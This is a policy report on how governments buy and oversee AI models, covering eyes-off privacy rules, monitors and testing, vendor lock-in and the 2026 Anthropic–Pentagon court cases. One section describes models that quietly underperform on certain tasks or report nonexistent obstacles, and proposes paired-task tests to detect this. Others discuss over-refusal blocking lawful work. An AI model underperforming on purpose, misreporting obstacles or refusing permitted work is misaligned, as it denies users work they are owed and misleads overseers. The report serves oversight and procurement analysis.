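In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That could help with later investigations, but the promise covers only preservation, so a customer would still need Anthropic to bring a retired model back into service.

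### Keeping prompts private and catching misuse

The developer of a deployed model is often best placed to recognise a malfunction, because it knows how the model normally behaves and may see the same fault elsewhere. But its engineers may need to read prompts and answers to investigate, and these can contain medical records or reveal whom an intelligence agency is watching.

GSA's March draft dealt with this through "eyes off" rules. A contractor's staff could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. They had to log and justify each occasion, and the government had to have access to the log. Letson and colleagues report that the June draft went further and required technical controls that prevent staff from viewing the data at all. The contractor's logs would record what the system did but not the content.

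These rules protect privacy well but make some misuse harder to catch. An employee who wants to break into a colleague's email might spread the plan over 20 harmless-looking questions. A classifier that checks each prompt separately could rate them all low-risk, while a person who read the whole conversation might recognise the plan. Under the June draft, that person would have to work for the agency.

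Malfunctions raise a similar problem. The March draft let contractors keep technical measurements, such as processing times and the length of answers, as long as these contained no government data and did not show how the government used the model. If answers suddenly doubled in length, the developer would know something had changed but would struggle to find the cause without seeing a prompt.

BSA wanted contractors to be allowed to use government inputs and outputs for security, preventing abuse and fixing faults. An agency could reasonably agree to this for particular incidents. BSA also asked for permission to use the material to develop and improve products, which would defeat much of the purpose of the restrictions. The Coalition raised a more basic problem, that integrators generally cannot stop a commercial model provider's staff from reviewing content. An integrator's promise that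 nobody will review the data may therefore do little to protect it unless the provider makes the same promise.

Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's prompts or the risk scores its monitor records, which keeps the Pentagon's secrets from the company. But the monitor cannot block anything, so a high score has no effect unless someone on the government's side reads it and acts. If the Pentagon used Claude for the domestic surveillance that Anthropic's terms prohibited, Anthropic's own monitor might record evidence that the company could not see.

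OpenAI's security-cleared engineers, by contrast, might notice if one of the company's classifiers was blocking legitimate work or an update had made answers worse, and they could explain the problem to colleagues who know the model. But the contract passages OpenAI has published do not show how much of a classified conversation its staff may read. The Pentagon also has to trust OpenAI's employees with more access than Anthropic has, even though it originally based its case against Anthropic on the danger of a supplier having access to a deployed model.

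An agency can get some of the benefit of both arrangements by having its own analysts review the full logs. When they find a fault, they can invent a prompt that reproduces it and send that to the developer. This works less well if the fault appears only with a particular secret document, in which case a cleared engineer may have to look at the original.

### What the government can test and demand to see

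The March draft reserved the government's right to run automated tests "at any time" on the system as its users had it configured. This matters because a model can behave differently with another system prompt or classifier. The contractor had to provide tools for running the tests. The government could share the results to help with repairs, but did not have to disclose the test questions. The parties could rewrite the notice terms in an individual order, but the evaluation rights were not on the list of terms they could change.

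Regular testing can also reveal unannounced changes. If an agency draws 500 new prompts of the same kind each week and the model normally passes 90%, chance alone will seldom move the weekly score by more than about three points. A fall to 85% would be a good reason to ask the host what it has changed.

BSA objected that many contractors lacked the tools for automated testing and could not design products to meet standards they had never seen. It asked for public benchmarks, advance notice and limits on how often the government could test. Those limits are reasonable, since large tests cost money and can slow a service down. Advance notice is more problematic in a hosted service, because a contractor that knows when a test will take place could tune the system for it. As a compromise, the June draft required the government to reveal more about its tests if it used them to take action against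 a contractor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends a similar programme for the Pentagon, which would lead its own tests, continue them throughout a model's life and keep the benchmarks in a shared repository. It also proposes measuring how well people and AI systems work together, which testing the model alone would miss.

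The March draft required contractors to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected security incident. They then had to send daily updates until they resolved it, and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. BSA wanted the 72 hours to start only when a contractor had confirmed an incident. That would prevent many false alarms, but an investigation can take weeks, and an agency may want to disconnect a system while the contractor is still unsure.

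The draft borrowed its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which mainly concerns threats to data and computer systems. If a model started giving confident but wrong advice on benefit claims, that might not count as an incident, because nobody had broken into a system or lost data. The draft required a separate channel for agencies to report such concerns without classifying them as incidents, but it set no deadline for the contractor to respond.

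An audit trail helps investigators work out what happened. The March draft required a system that reasoned in several steps, searched for documents or acted as an agent to summarise the steps it took. The system also had to identify its sources, with links and excerpts, and record which model handled a request and why. The model record matters because some services send easy questions to a cheaper model, so two employees using the same application may get answers from models of different quality.

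Records of an agent's actions are more reliable than explanations of them. A log of which files an agent opened comes from the software around the model, whereas a summary of the model's reasons may come from the model itself and can be wrong. Detailed trails are also hard to reconcile with the June draft's requirement for contractor logs without government content, because they may include source excerpts that the contractor must not see. The agency could keep the complete trail on its own systems and give the contractor a version with only the times and types of actions.

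### Work that a model leaves undone

Agencies worried about a supplier's limits tend to count refusals, which are easy to find in a log. That count would miss cases where a model accepts a task but does it badly, for example by abandoning a working solution or reporting an obstacle that does not exist.

An agency could look for this by giving the model pairs of equally difficult tasks. For example, it could describe one programming task as work for a civilian hospital and the other as work for a military unit. Tasks with known solutions work best, because without one a grader may accept a plausible excuse for failure.

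Suppose the model completes 60% of the hospital tasks and 50% of the military ones. Its completion rate is then a sixth lower on the military tasks, even if it refused none of them. The agency would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. It should repeat the comparison with each new version, which may have a gap that the old one did not.

An "any lawful use" clause also doesn't fully protect an agency from this kind of failure. The developer may permit the work as promised, and the model may accept every request, but the agency may still get poorer results than it paid for. A better contract term would set a minimum score on the agency's own tasks and require the developer to investigate if a new version scores below it.

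### What an outside auditor could see

An agency could also ask a developer to hire an outside auditor, who could normally examine only what the developer can see. At Anthropic, that could include how the company tests a new model and who can alter its weights. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights that Anthropic tested, which the Pentagon could compare with the copy it received. But Anthropic has no access to the Pentagon's prompts or risk scores, so it could not show them to an auditor.

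An auditor might be able to check how OpenAI sets its classifiers and who approves changes to them, but would need a security clearance and the government's permission to read classified conversations. The auditor might also be unable to see civilian agencies' data, because GSA's June draft prohibited contractors from sharing it with anyone the contract did not authorise.

An audit of this kind may therefore improve what developers do before delivery, but it is unlikely to reveal much about how a model performs once a government is using it. An agency that wants an independent opinion on that performance will have to give an auditor access to its own logs.

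## Vendor lock-in and its effects on safety

An agency that uses its own logs to find a serious fault in a model can complain to the supplier, but the complaint is more likely to be effective if the agency could switch suppliers. Vendor lock-in makes switching harder, which weakens the agency's bargaining position. Whether lock-in also makes the model less safe depends on which side needs the other more and on what each side wants.

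### What makes a supplier costly to leave

Suppose a department runs 40 applications on one company's model and wants to move them to a rival's. The amounts in this table are invented for illustration.

| What the department has to redo | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Connections between the model and the applications | $9 million |
| Prompts and tools tuned to the old model | $4 million |
| Adapters | $3 million |
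| Testing and security authorisation | $6 million |
| Staff training and lost working time | $2 million |
| **Total** | **$24 million** |

Each developer has its own way for software to send documents, call tools and report errors, so programmers may have to adapt every application when an agency changes models. An official complained to Vincent in September 2026 that staff could not connect their own software to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI on unclassified networks. The lack of connections makes the platform less useful, but it also means the Pentagon has less software to rebuild when it changes models.

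A prompt that gets careful answers from one model may get rambling or wrong ones from another, so someone has to rewrite and retest it. Adapters do not transfer at all, but the department can train new ones fairly cheaply if it kept the training examples.

Testing and authorisation may take the longest. Anthropic needed 18 months to get its Top Secret facility clearance, and a rival without one might wait as long. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) adds that classification rules make it harder for military programmes to evaluate alternatives or learn from each other.

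They also point out that people get used to a model's quirks and learn roughly how often it makes things up, and that this knowledge does not easily carry over to another model. Switching models is therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance. An analyst who checks dates because the old model often got them wrong may not notice when the new one makes up names.

### Low introductory prices

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates government-wide deals with technology companies. Its first AI deals cost agencies almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to agencies for $1 each for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026. The following month xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months, a price that would end in March 2027.

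Anthropic has already switched to the discounted usage charges that GSA announced in October 2026. An agency that barely uses Claude will pay very little, but its bill will grow as its use does. A percentage discount also gives little protection if Anthropic raises the undiscounted price.

A $1 price lets agency staff start using a model without a long purchasing process. By the time the supplier charges its ordinary price, they may have built applications and habits around the model that make the supplier hard to leave. GSA's deals with several companies reduce this risk, provided agencies try more than one model.

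### How much a supplier can extract

A simple model shows how switching costs turn into bargaining power. Let S be the cost of switching and T the number of years for which the agency will still need the service. A rival offers an equally good model, and the current supplier charges m dollars a year more than the rival. Staying costs the agency an extra m × T, while leaving costs S. The agency saves money by staying as long as m × T is less than S, so the supplier can charge up to

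m = S/T

a year extra before the agency gains by leaving. With the illustrative S of $24 million and a T of 3 years, that comes to $8 million a year.

The supplier can exploit lock-in by raising its price, offering worse terms, or both. If it repairs faults more slowly and the delays cost the agency $3 million a year, it can still raise the price by up to $5 million.

The US Department of Agriculture seems to have made a similar calculation. According to Bright and colleagues, it paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's competing product would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more.

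Competition for the original contract may offset some of this money through a lower initial price. Companies that expect to collect up to $24 million later can afford to bid very low at first, so an agency that overpays in later years might roughly break even. The discount does not offset weaker safeguards in the same way, because the agency receives it while members of the public may suffer the harm.

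The formula also assumes that the agency can switch immediately. If the move takes nine months, the supplier's power during those months depends on what it would cost the agency to have no model at all, which could be far more than $8 million a year. An agency may also be unable to find $24 million in a single year's budget, and so stay with a supplier that overcharges it by $10 million a year.

The assumption that an equally good rival exists can also fail. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, news reports cited by the District Court indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's new Mythos model. If no rival can match a capability, an agency that leaves its vendor loses that capability, and S does not include that loss.

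### What happened when agencies had to drop Claude

Agencies left Anthropic quickly once President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, which followed the dispute over the company's usage limits, gave them no choice. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day. State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove it as a subcontractor. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and by the end of that week Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models. The District Court found that one contractor had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

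These dates show that agencies can block a model quickly, but replacing it is much harder. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and then told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, so that work stopped, at least for a time, instead of moving to another supplier. A court suspended the order on 26 March, so we don't know how much a lasting ban would have disrupted the civilian agencies.

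The Pentagon had more trouble replacing Claude. Anthropic pointed out in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that Claude had been the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon therefore had no tested substitute there. In early March its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until around 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July TechNews reported that Breaking Defense had obtained a memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish the removal by 1 September.

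On 10 September, about a tenth of the Pentagon's classified work was still on Anthropic's models. Emil Michael said that day that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The process took about seven months, though the lawsuits may have caused part of the delay.

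Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had an incentive to describe the move as a success. But he conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it.

Other evidence suggests the dependence was serious while it lasted. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Commanders had reportedly come to rely on it so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. This account is second-hand, but the government's public actions are consistent with it. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies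 for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. His announcement on 27 February also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Lock-in was therefore weak where Claude was one chat tool among several, and much stronger where the military had built it into classified operations. Even there, the Pentagon stopped using Claude within months, whereas weapon programmes can depend on one manufacturer for decades. It also kept Maven and replaced only the model inside it. The Pentagon may now depend more on Palantir, whose software connects the models to military data, than on any model developer.

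TechNet and three other trade groups told the appeals court in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that some contractors would need at least six months to replace Claude. Companies had used it to write code throughout their products, and they often could not tell which lines it had written. The contractors also had to certify to the Pentagon that they had removed Claude, in some cases within weeks.

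The trade groups were supporting Anthropic and named no company or cost, so their estimate calls for some caution. They were also describing the cost of removing all of a supplier's work, which is higher than the cost of leaving the supplier. Code that Claude wrote keeps running after a contractor cancels its subscription. The contractor has to find and rewrite that code only if the government bans everything the model helped produce.

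Within days of the order, an investor in defence start-ups said that its portfolio companies were already replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

### When the buyer depends on the vendor

Suppose the developer in the earlier example loosens a classifier to save computing costs. The department would pay $5 million a year to have the old classifier back, but leaving the developer would cost it the equivalent of $8 million a year, so it stays. GSA's clause would require the developer to report the change, but the report would be of limited use to the department because leaving would still cost too much.

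So far, the case for this danger is theoretical. The Department of Agriculture's purchase shows that a large department will pay more to avoid switching, but not that it will accept a less safe product. Civilian agencies blocked Claude quickly, which suggests that many of them could leave a supplier whose safeguards weakened.

Dependence can also preserve safeguards, because a buyer that needs a model cannot easily insist that the supplier remove its limits. There is some evidence for this from autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, so it kept using the model even though Anthropic had refused its terms.

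This protection was weak because the two bans were only contract terms. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that depends on a product can also use legal powers to compel the vendor, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

When a buyer cannot remove a limit, the benefit depends on how useful that limit is. The CDC found that some limits block lawful work.

### When the vendor depends on the buyer, or the buyer can leave

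A developer can survive refusing a Pentagon demand if 5% of its revenue comes from the Pentagon, but probably not if 70% does, and in that case it may agree to remove a safeguard it believes in.

Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence on whether a large customer can wear down a supplier's limits. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions, although it may have thought them unnecessary for military users. It then kept the last two even though it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It expected the full set of measures to cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Anthropic also had a large commercial business, so its refusal is little evidence of what a company dependent on military contracts would do.

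The defence start-ups are closer to that position. The investor said that most of them worked on large defence contracts and were therefore "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". But they gave up a supplier, not a safeguard of their own. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals and combatant commanders had begun calling small AI companies. A young company whose first big customer is a military command would find it hard to refuse many of that customer's requests, but there is no public case yet of one removing a safeguard for this reason.

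A buyer that can switch easily may choose the least restrictive vendor. Of the four possibilities, this one has the best evidence. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that he "had many other vendors to choose from" and that those vendors had never raised such concerns. Three days later the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI, and it has since moved its classified work to companies that accept lawful operational use.

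However, OpenAI says it kept its own classifiers, so the Pentagon has not simply picked the vendor with the fewest limits. It also wants strong models and may accept some restrictions to get them. If several companies offered equally good models, OpenAI would have less power to keep its safeguards.

Easy switching could equally help a cautious buyer. If a health department finds that a model gives dangerous advice, it can move to a safer one, which gives developers that want its business a reason to improve. Easier switching gives the buyer more power over the vendor, but this makes models safer only when the buyer wants more safety than the vendor would otherwise provide.

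### Remedies and their costs

The department with 40 applications could make leaving cheaper. Suppose standard connections and good records cut the cost of connections from $9 million to $3 million, prompts from $4 million to $2 million and adapters from $3 million to $1 million. Suppose also that having a second supplier that has already passed the department's security checks cuts testing and authorisation from $6 million to $1 million. Staff costs stay at $2 million. S is then $9 million, and the most the supplier can extract falls from $8 million to $3 million a year. If the supplier would otherwise extract the full $8 million, the department could spend up to $5 million a year on these measures without losing money.

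**Open interfaces.** Bright and colleagues recommend putting a layer of software between applications and models, so that programmers can change the supplier in one place instead of 40. This works well for ordinary questions and answers, but the department has to give up features that only one developer offers or connect them separately. Someone also has to maintain the layer, and if a contractor owns it, the department may become locked in to that contractor.

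They also recommend ONNX, a standard file format for moving models between software systems. It can help an agency move models it holds, including open-weight ones, but not a hosted model whose weights it never receives. They argue that AI platforms can be independent of their vendors, citing military exercises that used data systems compatible with any supplier. Data is easier to move than a model's behaviour, so the exercises support a weaker claim.

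An agency that uses a standard connection still has to test each model before switching to it, because the connection also makes it easy to treat models as interchangeable. A new model may work through the same interface without the old one's classifiers, and users would see no difference.

**Export of data and custom work.** A contract can require the supplier to return the agency's training examples, prompts, test questions and logs in a common format. This is probably the best value of the remedies, because nearly all of that material can help adapt or check the next model. The agency has to pay for secure storage and for people to keep the material organized.

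Bright and colleagues would go further and require suppliers to deliver every model trained on government data, including its weights, with unlimited rights. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept that for a fully fine-tuned version of its commercial model. Agencies that insist on a copy could use escrow or open-weight models instead.

In November 2025 Hegseth announced that defence contractors must keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme. The Pentagon is now applying the same idea to its own use of AI models. A second supplier is expensive because an agency has to connect, test and authorise both suppliers' models, and repeat much of that work whenever either releases a new one. The agency should also give the second supplier some real work, or it may discover only in an emergency that the substitute does not perform well enough. Two models that run on the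 same company's cloud may also fail at the same time.

Having two models can also weaken refusals. Suppose one model refuses 95% of forbidden requests and the other refuses 80%. An employee who tries both gets an answer unless both refuse. If the refusals are independent, both models refuse only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time, which is worse than either model alone. The models would tend to refuse the same requests, so the figure would probably lie between 76% and 80%. An agency can reduce this problem by running its own classifier in front of every model, though it could also switch that classifier off.

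Besides retraining, the agency can agree early on a price for another two years of service or for help moving to a rival. If the introductory price is low, the contract should also limit the renewal price. A supplier that cannot raise its price can still take advantage of a locked-in agency by providing slower support or weaker safeguards, so the contract should specify those as well. Suppliers will charge for these promises, and some of the money will be wasted if a better model appears before the agency uses them.

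Representative Sara Jacobs's bill, the *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, would require the Pentagon to hold a competition for each purchase of cloud services, data infrastructure or foundation models. The bill's definition of foundation models is broad enough to cover frontier models. The Pentagon would have to favour systems that work across several companies' clouds, unless doing so was infeasible or seriously endangered national security. The Pentagon would also keep exclusive rights to access and use government data. Large suppliers that trained their commercial products on that data without permission would face fines or contract termination.

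The bill dates from April 2025 and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it becomes law first. It would require annual reports on competition in the AI market, with the first due on 15 January 2027.

Holding a competition for every purchase would make it harder for one company to become the Pentagon's only choice, but it would also delay purchases that officials already consider too slow. The bill sets no minimum standard for a model's safeguards, so suppliers could still compete by offering fewer of them. A minimum for every bidder would prevent that, if Congress or the Pentagon could agree on what it should contain.

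## The Anthropic dispute and the two court rulings

An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can accept them or leave, but a government can also use its legal powers against the supplier. In early 2026 the Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic and threatened to use a third. Courts in San Francisco and Washington then reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

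### From agreement to ban

Anthropic and the military worked together without open conflict until late 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon cleared it for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, and in July the Pentagon signed its two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time.

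The dispute began that autumn with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic it had to let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email, politely and in some detail.

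Amodei and Hegseth were blunter in public. In a long essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei replies publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
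| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months' grace for the Pentagon and similar users |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbids military contractors any commercial activity with it |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memo setting out the risk |
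| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designations under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | The San Francisco court suspends the president's order, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Anthropic wins most of its case in San Francisco |
| 25 September | Anthropic loses in Washington |

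Trump issued his order more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation only after Trump and Hegseth had announced their plans.

Hegseth's order also applied well beyond military work. An airline that flew soldiers and used Claude to answer passengers' emails would have had to stop doing one or the other.

On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

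### Two laws about supply chain risk

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it worried that the global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave civilian agencies a similar power in 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Pentagon can use either statute.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
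| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Most information technology the agency buys |
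| What the agency may do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for those systems | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for one purchase or a class of purchases |
| Warning to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

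Under both laws, the agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The agency must also notify Congress. Neither law lets the Pentagon ban a supplier from other departments or tell its contractors what to use in their private business.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on the same day because its challenges had different routes to court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in Washington concerns only the section 4713 notice, while the San Francisco case covered the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February.

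Section 3252 could block any lawsuit. If the government limits disclosure of its reasons, the law bars courts from reviewing what it did "under such authority". Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, argued in March that those words might protect only the decision to keep the reasons secret, not the designation. The San Francisco court did decide the case, after the government had put its whole record on the public docket.

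### The threat to compel supply

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused his terms, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders.

The two threats contradict each other. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to supply products the country urgently needs, while a supply chain designation stops the military from buying products considered too dangerous. Hegseth threatened both in response to the same refusal, so his choice between them could hardly have depended on whether Claude was safe. If he feared sabotage, forcing an unwilling company to keep supplying the model would have increased the danger.

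A government could try to reconcile them by arguing that the model was valuable and only the supplier's terms were dangerous. But then the problem would be a contract term, which neither law is an obvious way to fix.

It is also doubtful that the act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that a model retrained to refuse less was a new product. The government could have answered that a usage policy is not a term of sale in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department can also change how the rules apply to a particular order. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

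The designation had a similar contradiction. Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same post, required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. That requirement makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon had no time to give Anthropic notice and 30 days to respond. It does not by itself prove bad faith, because a phase-out is normal when an organisation removes equipment it relies on.

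### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Statements by government officials helped to prove the last point. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

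The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years without causing concern and nobody in the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the government would have acted even if Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms, so the refusal could not fully explain its actions.

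Governments normally have more freedom to react to their contractors' speech than to other people's, because they have to get work done. Lin held that this rule did not apply because the government had gone further than a customer ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from every agency and ordered private companies to shun it. She added that Anthropic would win even under this rule, because measures this broad had little to do with the risk of a sabotaged model.

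On due process, Lin accepted that Anthropic might have no right to any particular contract, but said it did have a right to be considered for government work like everyone else. The government had taken that right away, and damaged the company's reputation, without notice or a chance to reply. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the government should have given the company Hesai notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Notice could have made a difference to Anthropic as well, because Michael's memo assumed that the company could access deployed models, and Anthropic could quickly have corrected him.

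Lin also concluded that Congress wrote section 3252 to stop covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing in its record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

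Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael's "very close" email is strong evidence for this, since few officials try to close a deal with a company they suspect of sabotage. The government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model, which she also cited, are weaker evidence, because an agency might sensibly use a model to find software flaws and still not want it near weapons. But that distinction cannot justify an order banning Claude from every agency.

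Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued the point. She also dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action, and one claim against five departments and agencies that had taken only provisional steps.

Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, buy from a rival and insist that its next agreement permit any lawful use. Lin also suggested that the Pentagon could have used the ordinary rules for excluding contractors, which generally prohibit subcontracts of more than $45,000 with an excluded company. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well include the commercial version of Claude. The government's complaint that ordinary powers would not fully keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor so has some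 merit, although Michael's memo never mentioned it.

Thayer, whose institute had supported the Pentagon in court, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But he objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington were more cautious from the start. In April, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) also told the parties to address whether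 the court had jurisdiction.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all, while Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The court then asked for more briefs. By early June the Pentagon had ruled on a request to reconsider the designation, and later that month the judges combined Anthropic's original petition with a second one.

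On 25 September the court rejected both petitions by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, which upheld the Pentagon's position on the statutory, procedural and constitutional questions.

The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems created a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Reuters reports that the judges thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

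On procedure, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) summarises the holding as approval of an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds. That urgency allowed the Pentagon to act lawfully before giving Anthropic the notice that section 4713 normally requires. Section 3252 has no comparable notice rule, so Lin had looked to the Constitution and found no emergency.

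The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

Katsas's concern about a model that stops working is reasonable. Models trained to refuse some requests do sometimes refuse legitimate ones, as the CDC discovered, and such a refusal during a battle could get people killed. But Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, which cannot make a model stop. His concern applies here only if one assumes that Anthropic would build the limits into a later version, or that its existing training already made the model too restrictive for military use.

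Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. (Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this must be a slip for "did not", since falling within it would have supported the designation.) If she is right, it does not matter how much the court should trust Hegseth's judgement about the size of the risk, because Congress did not give him power over this kind of risk.

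The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also criticizes the majority's reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objecting that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. The difference matters for the word "manipulate." In everyday speech, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain orders might be said to manipulate its design. But in section 4713 the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read the last item in such a list as similar in meaning to the others. On that reading, a refusal that the developer has openly announced would not count as manipulation.

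### The same technical question in two courts

Both courts had to consider whether Anthropic could disable or change a model that the military was already using. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not, which refuted the main argument in Michael's memo. The point mattered much less in Washington, where Katsas had said at the hearing that the Pentagon would have cause for concern even without a kill switch.

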